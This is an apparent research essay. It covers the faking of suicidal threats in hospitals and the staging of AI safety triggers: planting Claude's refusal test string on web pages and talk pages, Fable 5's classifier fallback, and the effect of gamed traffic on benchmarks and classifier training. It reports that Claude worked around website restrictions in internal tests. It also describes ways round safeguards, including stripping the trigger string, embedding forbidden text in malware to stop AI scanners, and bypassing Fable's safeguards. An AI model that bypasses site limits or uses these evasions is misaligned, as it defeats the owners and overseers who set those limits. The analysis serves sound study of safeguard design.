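About three quarters of the suspected malingerers in Park and colleagues' study had a psychiatric diagnosis, and they most commonly stood to gain care for an unmet clinical need. A psychiatrist's letter about Rumschik and Appel's study, also titled *Malingering in the Psychiatric Emergency Department*, describes patients who faked acute symptoms to get addiction treatment that they needed and couldn't find elsewhere.

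*Characteristics and Six-Month Outcome of Patients who use Suicide Threats* (Lambert and Bonner, 1996) reviewed the records of 45 people who had made suicide threats to improve their chances of admission and 92 who had not. Those who made the threats were more likely to be homeless, dependent on drugs or alcohol, and in trouble with the law. Suicide attempts over the next six months were uncommon in both groups.

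This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't justify ignoring a threat. Even if none of the 45 had attempted suicide, the true six-month rate in such patients could be as high as 8%. A hospital had also assessed the people in the comparison group, so similar outcomes don't mean that either group was safe.

*Self-Harm in Prison* (Dear, Thomson and Hills, 2000) reports interviews with 74 prisoners within three days of an incident of self-harm. Eighteen gave manipulative motives, but only six of these showed low suicidal intent, and three had injured themselves in ways that posed at least a moderate risk to life. Self-harm is more serious than a verbal threat, so these proportions may not apply to emergency departments, but they do show that a person can want something from staff and also want to die.

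A patient at a veterans' hospital in Washington, DC, died by suicide six days after an emergency physician dismissed their request for a bed. According to VA OIG's *Inadequate Emergency Department Care and Physician Misconduct* (2020), an official inspection, the patient was in their 60s, had run out of a sedative and an opioid painkiller, and wanted admission for withdrawal. An outpatient psychiatrist judged the suicide risk to be moderate and recommended admission. Later that day, a psychiatry resident recorded that the patient denied suicidal thoughts, rated the risk as mild and recommended discharge. When the patient refused to leave, the emergency physician wrote that they were "clearly malingering" and called the police to escort them out.

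The inspectors found no record that the resident, the physician or a physician assistant had reviewed the patient's relevant history. In Zwick and colleagues' case, old records helped expose probable faking, but here the outpatient psychiatrist's notes from the same day would have supported the patient's request.

Admission might not have saved this patient. *Beyond risk* (2025) argues that psychiatric admissions do not appear to prevent suicide, and cites a suicide rate about 100 times the global average in the first three months after discharge. Much of that difference probably reflects how ill people are when hospitals admit them. Even so, a doctor who doubts a threat also has to consider what other help the patient may need, whether or not they are admitted.

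### What clinicians advise

*Discharging your patients who display contingency-based suicidality* tells doctors not to dismiss suicidal statements, even from a patient who seems to be bargaining. Before discharge, they should assess the current risk, record why more hospital care wouldn't help, and work out a safety plan with the patient. They should also contact whoever will provide follow-up care and ask a colleague for a second opinion. The doctor can therefore refuse the bed without deciding whether the patient is lying.

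Zwick and colleagues advise against accusing the patient. They suggest asking about other possible causes of the visit, which lets the patient "reveal their true need" without first having to confess. A man who admits that he needs somewhere to sleep can then get help with that. Zwick and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this advice. *Malingering in Psychiatric Admission. Safety vs. Secondary Gain* (Chunarova, Migliaccio and Raai, 2026) reports that psychiatric settings still have no standardized guidelines for assessing malingering. It recommends that treatment include social support such as housing.

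Appel also favors meeting the need directly, and suggests that hospitals run a homeless shelter next to the psychiatric emergency room. He writes that it makes little sense to give someone a $750 examination when all they want is a $5 sandwich. For people with worse motives, such as avoiding a court date, he proposes a central registry where clinicians could report them. This could stop someone from trying the next hospital, but other hospitals would also see any label given by mistake.

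Some experimental evidence supports providing housing. In *A randomized trial of permanent supportive housing for chronically homeless persons*, Raven, Niedzwiecki and Kushel (2020) studied 423 people in California who often used emergency rooms, hospitals or jails. They offered subsidized housing with support services to 199 people chosen by lottery, while the rest got the usual help. The housing group had 38% fewer psychiatric emergency visits, with a plausible range of 9% to 57%. Hospital stays and total emergency visits didn't clearly change.

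The trial didn't measure faking, and stable housing may also prevent real crises. The result supports Appel's approach either way, because fewer people end up in the psychiatric emergency room. The trial may also understate the effect, because 36% of the comparison group found housing through other programs.

### What carries over to chatbots

Hospital patients and chatbot users can both fake a trigger that depends on something only they know for certain. Published rules can help them do it, and OpenAI's ad rules are as easy to find as New York's legal criteria for hospital admission. Appel recalls a patient who recited those criteria almost word for word and then produced a photocopy of the statute.

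Someone who would otherwise sleep outside may accept hours of waiting and questioning, and even the risk of unnecessary antipsychotic drugs, for a warm bed. A chatbot user has much less to gain but needs only a few seconds to try. The hospital rates therefore can't be used to correct OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in distress.

The two settings also differ in what it costs to believe a false threat. Let c be the harm of treating a staged threat as genuine, C the harm of dismissing a genuine one, and P the chance that the threat is genuine. Believing it does less harm on average when

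P > c / (c + C)

If dismissing a genuine threat is 99 times as bad as wasting a hospital bed, the doctor should admit anyone whose threat has more than a 1% chance of being genuine. If the ward is full and the bed would otherwise go to someone in equal danger, the two mistakes are equally bad and the threshold rises to 50%.

For a chatbot that only changes its tone or shows a crisis line, c is tiny. If c were a hundredth of the harm of a wasted bed and C stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about one in 10,000. A chatbot should therefore respond supportively to almost any threat, even one that is probably staged. The threshold is higher for calling the police or alerting a relative, because a false alarm then takes up other people's time and worries them.

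A chatbot also has fewer ways than hospital staff to check whether a threat is sincere. Staff can examine a patient, watch them for hours, call other hospitals and have several people ask the same questions. A chatbot could ask more questions, but someone in real distress might find them exhausting and leave.

The clinicians' advice about the underlying need is easier to apply to software, because a chatbot company can add a switch that users can operate openly much faster than a hospital can build a shelter.

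## Website owners who use Claude's refusal test string to keep it away

Until the spring of 2026, Claude stopped responding when it read a certain test string, so some website owners put the string on their pages to keep Claude away. This set off the refusal in strangers' conversations, so the owners didn't experience it themselves. There is direct evidence that they did this on purpose, because they wrote about it or did it in public. Nobody seems to have counted the sites involved.

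### Why the string existed

Programs built on Claude often display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a classifier detects a policy violation partway through, the answer stops, and in 2025 the program received no message to show the user. The program also has to remove the refused part from the conversation, or Claude will refuse every later message.

Developers needed a way to check that their software could handle a refusal from Claude. They could have sent a prohibited request, but Claude might not have refused it, and few people want to write such a request at work. In *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, Anthropic published a long string that they could send as a prompt instead. Frichette explains that the string contained nothing harmful and produced a refusal every time.

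Antivirus programs have had a similar test since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file, named after a European antivirus institute, contains 68 harmless characters that most antivirus programs report as if they were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

The EICAR file caused false alarms too. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a paper from an industry group, describes how some products reported any file that contained the string, even in the middle of a document. A real worm began with the string, and many products mistook it for the harmless test. In 2003, EICAR and the antivirus companies agreed on a stricter definition. The string must come at the start of the file, only blank characters may follow it, and the file can't exceed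 128 characters, so a web page that quotes the string doesn't count as the test file.

Anthropic told developers to send Claude's refusal test string as the prompt, but the string also worked inside a web page or file that Claude read. If Claude had refused only when the string was the entire prompt, developers could still have run their basic test, and website owners would have had no use for the string.

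### The string on aphyr's blog

The blogger aphyr tested the string in January 2026 before adding it to every page of his site. He found that Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of downloading it again, so a newly added string could seem to have no effect. He avoided this by giving each test page a new address, such as test1.html and test2.html. He expected the stored copies of his blog to take a few days to expire.

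In his tests, the string also had to be marked as computer code to stop Claude, which ignored it in the page's header and in ordinary paragraphs. A reader commented that the string hadn't seemed to work on their own sites, where they hadn't marked it as code. The marking may matter because software often converts web pages to a simpler text format before a model reads them. Some converters add backslashes to the underscores in ordinary text, which would break up the string, but leave code unchanged.

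When aphyr then asked Claude about a page on his blog, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The string therefore worked, but he published his post too early to show whether it reduced his AI-generated spam. It could only have helped against spammers who had Claude read his blog, and would not have affected those who used ChatGPT.

Other people copied the idea. *of agents and refusals* (2026), a February 13 post on another personal site, includes the string and mentions that it had circulated a couple of days earlier. The post also includes a second Anthropic test string, for a different feature, and a third that seems to be a joke. The third contains a film encryption key that people once spread online in defiance of legal threats, so the site's owner may have enjoyed protesting as much as keeping Claude away.

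### The string on a Wikipedia talk page

In early March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that ran on Claude and wrote articles without a person approving each edit. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated on March 6, and the agent confirmed that it was an AI. The editor then posted the string on the account's talk page, a public page for messages to that user. The agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account. The editor who posted the string called it a test, but it was also a way to stop an unwanted bot, so it counts as both probing and staging.

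In a post on the agent's blog, clawtom writes that the logs of the interrupted sessions showed usage policy violations. The agent seemed to be doing something wrong, so the operator first took away its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept failing, probably because the string was still in the saved conversation. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then cleared the saved conversation and added code that replaces the string before Claude reads it.

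An editor posted the string again several days later, and this time the agent kept going. The Wikipedian reports that an editor found evidence in the public history of the agent's code that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. This explains why two other accounts, which fit only the second attempt, seem to contradict the account of the first. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the kill switch didn't work, and TomWikiAssist (2026), in *The Interrogation*, states that the string has no effect on the agent's responses.

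The blog isn't an independent source, because the operator told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" the agent write about Wikipedia. However, The Wikipedian's account supports the main point, that the string stopped the agent once and then failed.

The operator's fix also shows that the string gave little protection against someone who knew about it. A professional spammer could have filtered it out the same way, but someone who just asked Claude to summarize a blog post probably wouldn't have known why the chat stopped.

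### When Anthropic disabled it

Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the change. Its documentation still included the string in September 2025, but the May 13, 2026 version of the same page, *Streaming refusals*, did not. The removal doesn't prove that Claude had stopped reacting to the string; the evidence for that is still Frichette's note from May. Since the string still worked on Wikipedia in early March, Anthropic probably disabled it between then and the end of May.

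It is also unclear how Anthropic did this. Frichette reports that the string no longer triggers the refusal at all, although the company could have kept the test for prompts and ignored the string in web pages, much as EICAR narrowed its definition. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* still listed no replacement. Developers therefore seem to have lost a convenient test because other people used it for something else.

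Website owners may not know about the change either, since a page with the string looks the same as before. They would have to ask Claude about the page to discover that the string does nothing.

### Official ways to block Claude

Owners can also keep Claude away without a safety trigger. Anthropic runs three bots that visit websites, and an owner can block each of them in robots.txt, a text file that tells bots which pages they may visit. Anthropic says its bots obey these instructions and don't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes other options, including a request to block a particular address, which requires proof of ownership.

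| Method | What it is meant to prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block ClaudeBot | Anthropic collecting the site's future content for training | Claude can still fetch pages for users |
| Block Claude-User | Claude fetching pages when users ask about them | The site may be harder to find through Claude |
| Block Claude-SearchBot | Anthropic indexing the site for search | The site may be harder to find through Claude |
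| "No AI training" signal | Anthropic using the content for training | Anthropic only began recognizing it on October 30, 2026 |
| "noindex" tag | The page appearing in Claude's web searches | The page may also disappear from ordinary search engines |
| Password | Anyone without the password reading the page | Human readers need the password too |

Many large sites use these options. For *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) checked the robots.txt files of 35 mostly British sites in September. Eleven blocked Claude-User, and seven blocked only the training bot. Saxton chose the sites by hand, so the proportions may not apply to the whole web.

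Blocking Claude-User in robots.txt would have been the openly available option closest to what aphyr wanted. It stops Anthropic's own bot, but a spammer can download a blog with another program and paste the text into Claude. The test string would have been copied along with the text. Claude can sometimes get around the block too. Saxton points out that if a user lets Claude run commands on their computer, it can download pages with general-purpose tools. CNN's server rejected a request that identified itself as Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request.

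The Wikipedia editor had even less choice, because only the people who run Wikipedia can change its robots.txt file. Blocking Claude there would also affect every reader who asks Claude about an article. The editor could still edit a talk page, as anyone with an account can.

Some owners may also doubt that Claude will respect their instructions. Saxton found that one fetch from Amazon went ahead even though Amazon's robots.txt blocks Claude-User, but it returned no product information. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude had worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use. Anthropic disclosed this in October, months after the string had stopped working, so it can't have motivated aphyr or the Wikipedia editor. But it does give owners a reason to want something that works even when Claude ignores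 robots.txt.

### Refusals recorded against the wrong person

A user who fakes distress in ChatGPT has to put up with the more cautious answers, but an owner who plants a trigger has no such drawback, because it is the visitor's conversation that stops. In the condition for when staging is worthwhile, k is therefore close to zero for the owner, however large the harm to visitors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner spends ten minutes adding the string to a site's template. Over a year, 300 people ask Claude about the site, and each loses five minutes working out what happened and starting again, for a total of 25 hours. The owner would still benefit if avoiding Claude were worth more to them than ten minutes of effort.

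The refusal also appears in the visitor's records, not the website owner's. TomWikiAssist's logs showed policy violations although the agent had only read a message on its own talk page. Anthropic's documentation advises developers to track refusals to find problems with their prompts, so a developer could spend hours rewriting a prompt when the cause was a web page. The policy category now returned with a refusal wouldn't help, because it doesn't identify who wrote the text that triggered the classifier.

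Planting the string could distort safety telemetry more than users who trigger refusals on purpose do, because one planted string can affect many people and cause several refusals for each. Suppose 100 users a week send Claude a prohibited request and give up after one refusal. Another 200 ask Claude to open a page containing the string, don't understand what went wrong and send three more messages in the same conversation. Claude refuses those too, because the string is still in its context.

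| | Users | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a prohibited request | 100 | 100 |
| Opened a page with the string | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 900 |

Only a third of these users made a prohibited request, and those requests account for 11% of the refusals. If Anthropic warned or suspended accounts after four refusals in a week, it would act against all 200 innocent visitors and none of the users who made prohibited requests. There is no public evidence that Anthropic punished anyone because of the test string. Anthropic knew the exact string, so it could easily have left refusals caused by it out of its statistics.

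Ordinary alarming text is much harder to filter out because it has no fixed wording. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports that at least one malware developer has planted such text to make AI scanners stop. Frichette warns that someone could also put the test string in their own messages to prevent an automated compliance checker built on Claude from reviewing them. Unlike aphyr, the people who plant the trigger in these cases have something to hide.

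A provider could reduce the confusion by recording whether the flagged text came from the user's message or from a page the model fetched. This wouldn't settle every case, since a user can paste a stranger's text into a message, or put a prohibited request on a web page and ask Claude to read it. But the record would still have given TomWikiAssist's operator a reason to check the talk page first.

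## Claude hands flagged requests to another model

When a website's test string set off Claude's safeguards, the conversation stopped. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, usually passes a flagged request to a weaker model instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

Anthropic has documented this fallback in detail, and outside testers have measured how it affects benchmark scores. The testers triggered it by accident, so this evidence doesn't show that anyone triggers it on purpose to reach the other model.

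### What the classifiers look for

At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic has since changed which requests it flags several times. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier, added before Fable returned on July 1, that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The August update removed most biology fallbacks. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity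 interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Anyone who wanted to trigger the handoff on purpose would have to keep up with these changes. In June, a question about a blood test might have been enough to reach Opus. Since August, Fable should answer most everyday health questions itself, so a request would have to resemble professional virology or drug design to reach Opus.

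A stray keyword may not be enough either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the cybersecurity checks on Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and if it flags one, a second model judges the exchange. If Fable's checks work similarly, an alarming word in a cake recipe could set off the probe but still pass the second check.

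The same message can also trigger a switch on one model but not on another. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the more capable Opus 5.5 hands dual-use biology requests (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) to Opus 5. Opus 5 doesn't hand off any biology requests.

### Differences between the apps and the API

In Claude's apps, the switch is automatic. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. If users turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged", a flagged message pauses the conversation until they edit it or send it to a weaker model themselves. Turning it off doesn't weaken the protection, because Fable still won't answer the flagged message.

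The API, which developers use to connect their own programs to Claude, doesn't switch models unless the developer asks for it. Developers can accept Anthropic's recommended fallback or name up to three models themselves. If they do neither and Fable declines a request at the start, the program gets an empty reply. That reply counts as a successful response, so a monitoring system that checks only for errors will miss it, even though the developer's customers could be seeing a blank screen.

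For about an hour after a fallback, the API also sends requests in the same conversation directly to the model that took over, provided they allow fallback. Anthropic stores a fingerprint of the conversation rather than its text, and warns developers that the API may try Fable again at any time.

This saves developers from paying for a refusal on every turn. The checks read the whole conversation, so an earlier virology question can make Fable decline a later request for a cake recipe. Anthropic warns app users that Claude may fall back again if they switch back to Fable while the flagged message is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the message first.

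### What else changes with the model

A user whose request falls back gets a model with different abilities and style. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 scored roughly 5 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the company's overall index and 8 points higher on a coding test called Vibe Code Bench. Someone who stays on Opus after one virology question may therefore get worse code afterward. The tests measured accuracy, not tone, so they don't show whether anyone would prefer Opus's style.

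Opus also starts with less information. It normally can't read Fable's private reasoning from earlier in the conversation, so the API leaves it out. If Fable made a plan but didn't include it in an answer, Opus would have to work it out again. The user also waits longer, because Opus responds only after Fable's declined attempt.

In projects that use several AI agents, only the agent that received the refusal switches models, so Opus might write one part of a program while Fable writes the rest.

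### What a refusal costs

Anthropic charges API customers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains to developers that, at Fable 5's launch, a refusal before any output was free and a second attempt by Opus was discounted. Customers pay less for a model to reread a long conversation if it has stored a processed copy. Opus can't use Fable's copy and has to make its own, but Anthropic charged as if Opus's copy already existed.

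The discount is still available as a credit. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, developers who write their own retry code must claim it within five minutes, and the new request must match the refused one in every part that shapes the prompt.

By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for some refusals that had been free. These are the current rules for Fable.

| Reason for the flag | Model that answers in the apps | Charge for a refusal before any output |
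|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's internal reasoning | None | Yes |
| Other harms under the usage policy | Not specified | No |

If the classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for the text Fable has already written, whatever the category.

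Anthropic aims the charge at large-scale attacks on its safeguards and applies it only in categories where the company has measured few false alarms. Anthropic says these categories may change as it keeps measuring.

Suppose a developer asks Fable 5.2 to summarize a virology paper in 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a research paper in PDF form contains about 125,000 tokens and lists Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 and $40. If Fable answered, the summary would cost $1.08. If Fable refuses before writing anything, the refusal costs $1.00 and Opus 5's summary costs another $0.68, assuming that neither model has a stored copy of the paper and both count the same number of tokens. The developer pays $1.68, compared with $0.68 if they had asked Opus 5 first. Under the June rules, the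 refusal would have added nothing to the bill.

The charge depends on the request's length, not on how suspicious it is. A refused request of 400 tokens costs about a third of a cent, so someone could send about 300 of them for the price of the developer's single refusal. This would hardly discourage someone trying a few phrasings. It matters more to someone sending 10 million such requests, which would cost $32,000.

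Innocent users can also pay for refusals, even if the classifier makes few mistakes. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope, but that scope includes dual-use research. A flag on a vaccine researcher's honest virology question therefore counts as correct, and the researcher pays for the refusal. Research teams can apply to a verification program for adjusted safeguards, but applying takes more effort than choosing Opus.

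If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the charges could fall on innocent users even with a low rate of false alarms.

The charge makes staging even less attractive to someone who wants an answer from Opus and could choose that model directly. Neither Axios nor the testers and researchers who wrote about Fable describe anyone seeking the fallback for its own sake. Instead, Axios reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

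A charge can't deter people who plant triggers for others, because they don't pay it. A web page full of alarming biology could make a visitor's request fall back to Opus, and the visitor would pay for that. But the planted text would achieve less than the old test string, because Opus might still read the page and answer.

### The limits on AI development that users couldn't see

The AI development category began as a hidden limit. Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for requests about developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Its examples include designing AI chips and building training infrastructure. The launch announcement promised to inform users about every fallback in the other categories but, as *Thoughts on Claude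 Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, didn't mention these interventions.

Accounts differ on what the hidden limit did. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to modify requests and steer the model without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a silent switch to a less capable model. Either way, the user would have received a weaker answer without knowing why.

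The statement infuriated AI researchers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who called it "shockingly hostile".

By June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic had apologized and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. API users would get a reason for each refusal. Because of the suspension on June 12, few people could have seen the visible fallback before July. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models and partly for national security.

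*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so those safeguards have to be robust, which takes time. It thought it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false positives.

Hiding a safety behavior would also make it harder to trigger on purpose. A person who adds a trigger to get another model needs to know whether it worked, and they can see this immediately from the label on Claude's answers. With a hidden limit, they could only guess from the quality of the answer.

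But innocent users couldn't recognize a false alarm either, so they couldn't report it to Anthropic, which asks for such reports so that it can improve the classifiers. Hidden limits would also have been worse than refusals for anyone comparing AI models, because a deliberately weakened answer would have looked like the best Fable could do.

### Benchmark scores that combined two models

Fable's visible fallback still caused trouble for independent testers, who wanted to measure one model but sometimes got answers from two. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

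The API's one-hour memory makes this harder. When a later request goes directly to Opus, the answer doesn't mark a switch, because Fable never received that request. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs, so they tell developers to check the usage record, which lists every model that handled the request.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, counted Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score when Fable fell back to Opus. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, where Fable came first with 64.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, Fable refused 9% of the questions but got a record score of 53%.

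In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with help from Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Opus had therefore correctly answered about 38% of all the questions. The overall Vals Index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks involved the restricted subjects.

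Agents' Last Exam, which sets long tasks for AI agents, reports separate results for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and tasks where Opus took over. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate on tasks where Opus took over was 17.6%. The combined score was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5, so including the fallbacks doubled the gap from one point to two. Agents' Last Exam also reports that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but this doesn't quite fit the other figures, since the combined score would be about 21% if Opus had taken over that many.

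Fable 5.1 had the same problem in September, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a third score for only the tasks Fable handled without a fallback.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Fallback answers count | Fallbacks count as failures | Only tasks without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
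| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

Fable and its fallbacks passed 60 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. Fable completed 28 of those alone, which is 10.7% of all tasks, or 41.8% of the 67 tasks without fallback. The higher figure could mislead, because the tasks that didn't trigger a classifier may also have been easier.

Each score measures something different. A developer who uses fallback will care most about the first, and one who doesn't will care about the second. The third is closest to a measure of Fable itself, but only on the subjects that Anthropic lets it handle. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. This was true for outsiders in the restricted subjects, but it is too strong a claim for the other subjects. On the Vals Index, even the harshest way of counting lowered the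 score by only 0.22 points.

Anthropic can make a better comparison because Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards seem to have lowered performance only slightly there. In cybersecurity, according to Fable 5's system card, fallback made the model perform much like Opus 4.8 because Opus was doing the work.

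Comparisons over time are also difficult because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers without changing the model. For example, Fable 5 probably refused fewer biology questions after the August update. A tester who counted refusals as failures might then have reported a large improvement in scientific knowledge, even though the model had not changed.

### How staged triggers would distort an evaluation

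The testers used fixed sets of questions, so nobody could add staged triggers to them. Users could do so in an evaluation built from their traffic.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on Fable with Opus as the fallback, and its users can't choose the model. The company checks 1,000 conversations to see how often the user got a good answer. At first, 40 of them fell back to Opus by accident, and Opus answered 28 of those well, or 70%. Fable handled the other 960 and answered 768 well, or 80%.

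Then a rumor spreads that Opus writes nicer cover letters. In the next sample, 160 users add a paragraph of alarming biology to easy writing requests. Fable would have done well on 152 of these, while Opus does well on 144. The other 840 conversations are the same as before, and neither model has changed.

| Treatment of fallbacks | Before staging | After staging |
|---|---|---|
| Count Opus's answers as Fable's | 79.6% | 78.8% |
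| Count them as failures | 76.8% | 61.6% |
| Leave them out | 80.0% | 77.0% |

All three scores fall. Counting fallbacks as failures lowers the score most because it treats 160 mostly satisfied users as if they had received nothing. Leaving fallbacks out lowers it because this removes easy requests, so the ones left for Fable are harder on average. Counting Opus's answers changes the score least, but the score then measures Opus as well as Fable.

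Staging would be less common than in the example. If ten users in 1,000 did it instead of 160, counting fallbacks as failures would lower the score by about one point. That could still change a ranking, since Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were only one point apart on the Agents' Last Exam tasks that Fable completed alone.

The company could look up which model answered, but the record wouldn't show the user's motive. Reading the requests would expose many of the crude cases, such as virology added to a cover letter request, because few people would have another reason to include it.

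Staged triggers could also spoil a test of the classifier. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days by default, partly to find and reduce false positives. Suppose it built a test from 100 flagged conversations that reviewers had accepted as risky biology, but 30 of them were harmless requests with convincing virology added. A better classifier might catch all 70 genuine cases and let Fable answer the 30 staged ones. Its measured recall would be 70%, although it had missed nothing dangerous. The old classifier had flagged all 100, so it would score 100%, and Anthropic might keep it as a result.

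## Training a safety classifier on traffic that users have gamed

A staged trigger can inflate counts such as OpenAI's weekly estimates, and it can also affect later users if the provider trains its next classifier on that conversation. There don't seem to be any published cases of a safety classifier getting worse this way. Providers have described where some of their training data comes from, and researchers have proved general results about people who game classifiers, but any estimate of the damage has to use invented numbers.

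### How OpenAI used live messages in 2022

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of this content was so rare that random sampling found hardly any. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts, or about one in 2,500, included self-harm.

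The team used the current classifier to choose training messages for the next one. It drew a large random sample of live messages, masked personal information and had the classifier score them. People then labeled some messages picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team added these to the training data, trained a new classifier and repeated the process. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 messages each, 1.85% of the messages chosen this way involved self-harm, compared with 0.09% of random ones.

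After training on public and synthetic data, the classifier scored 0.086 for self-harm on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its score rose to 0.621 after the team added 60,000 labeled live messages.

The same method would also be very good at collecting staged triggers, because they work only if the classifier gives them a high score, and the team looked for messages with high scores.

The team checked for phrases that the classifier relied on too much. It sometimes rated "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful. The team found such phrases by deleting words from an example until its score dropped, then added new examples to correct for them. This works when the phrase is harmless in itself, but it would help much less with a staged suicidal remark, because the classifier is supposed to flag those words.

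### Where newer classifiers get their data

Many newer classifiers learn mainly from text written by other language models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers this way for chemical weapons and similar dangers. The company wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and purifying restricted chemicals (forbidden). A language model then wrote requests and answers for each kind, and Anthropic produced more by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as attempts to bypass the safeguards. It also added harmless examples from outside contractors rather than from Claude's users, so users could not get a staged trigger into this data by typing it into Claude.

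Anthropic used the same approach for the August 2026 update to Fable's biology safeguards. It rewrote the constitution, made new training data from it and retrained the classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier built from about 1.26 million generated prompts. Nearly half are harmless prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones, which should make it harder for the classifier to rely on a single alarming phrase.

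Developers still use real conversations to set thresholds for these classifiers and test them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, chose the thresholds for several of their classifiers so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They ran their final system on Claude's live traffic for a month without letting it affect any answers, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. They suggest that training data more like live traffic could produce better classifiers.

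Anthropic's terms allow it to use such traffic. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users choose whether the company could train on their chats, partly to detect harmful content more accurately. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic still uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve detection, even if the user has opted out. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same exception.

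A person who has opted out may therefore still contribute to the training data by staging a trigger, if the resulting flag leads to a safety review, while their ordinary conversations stay out of it. The terms permit Anthropic to use this data but don't show that it does. Anthropic has described a classifier that shows Claude users a banner with crisis resources, but has not said where its training data comes from. Ash's live classifier is a clearer example of a distress classifier that staged triggers could affect, because it learned from real usage.

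### How staging can switch off a useful phrase

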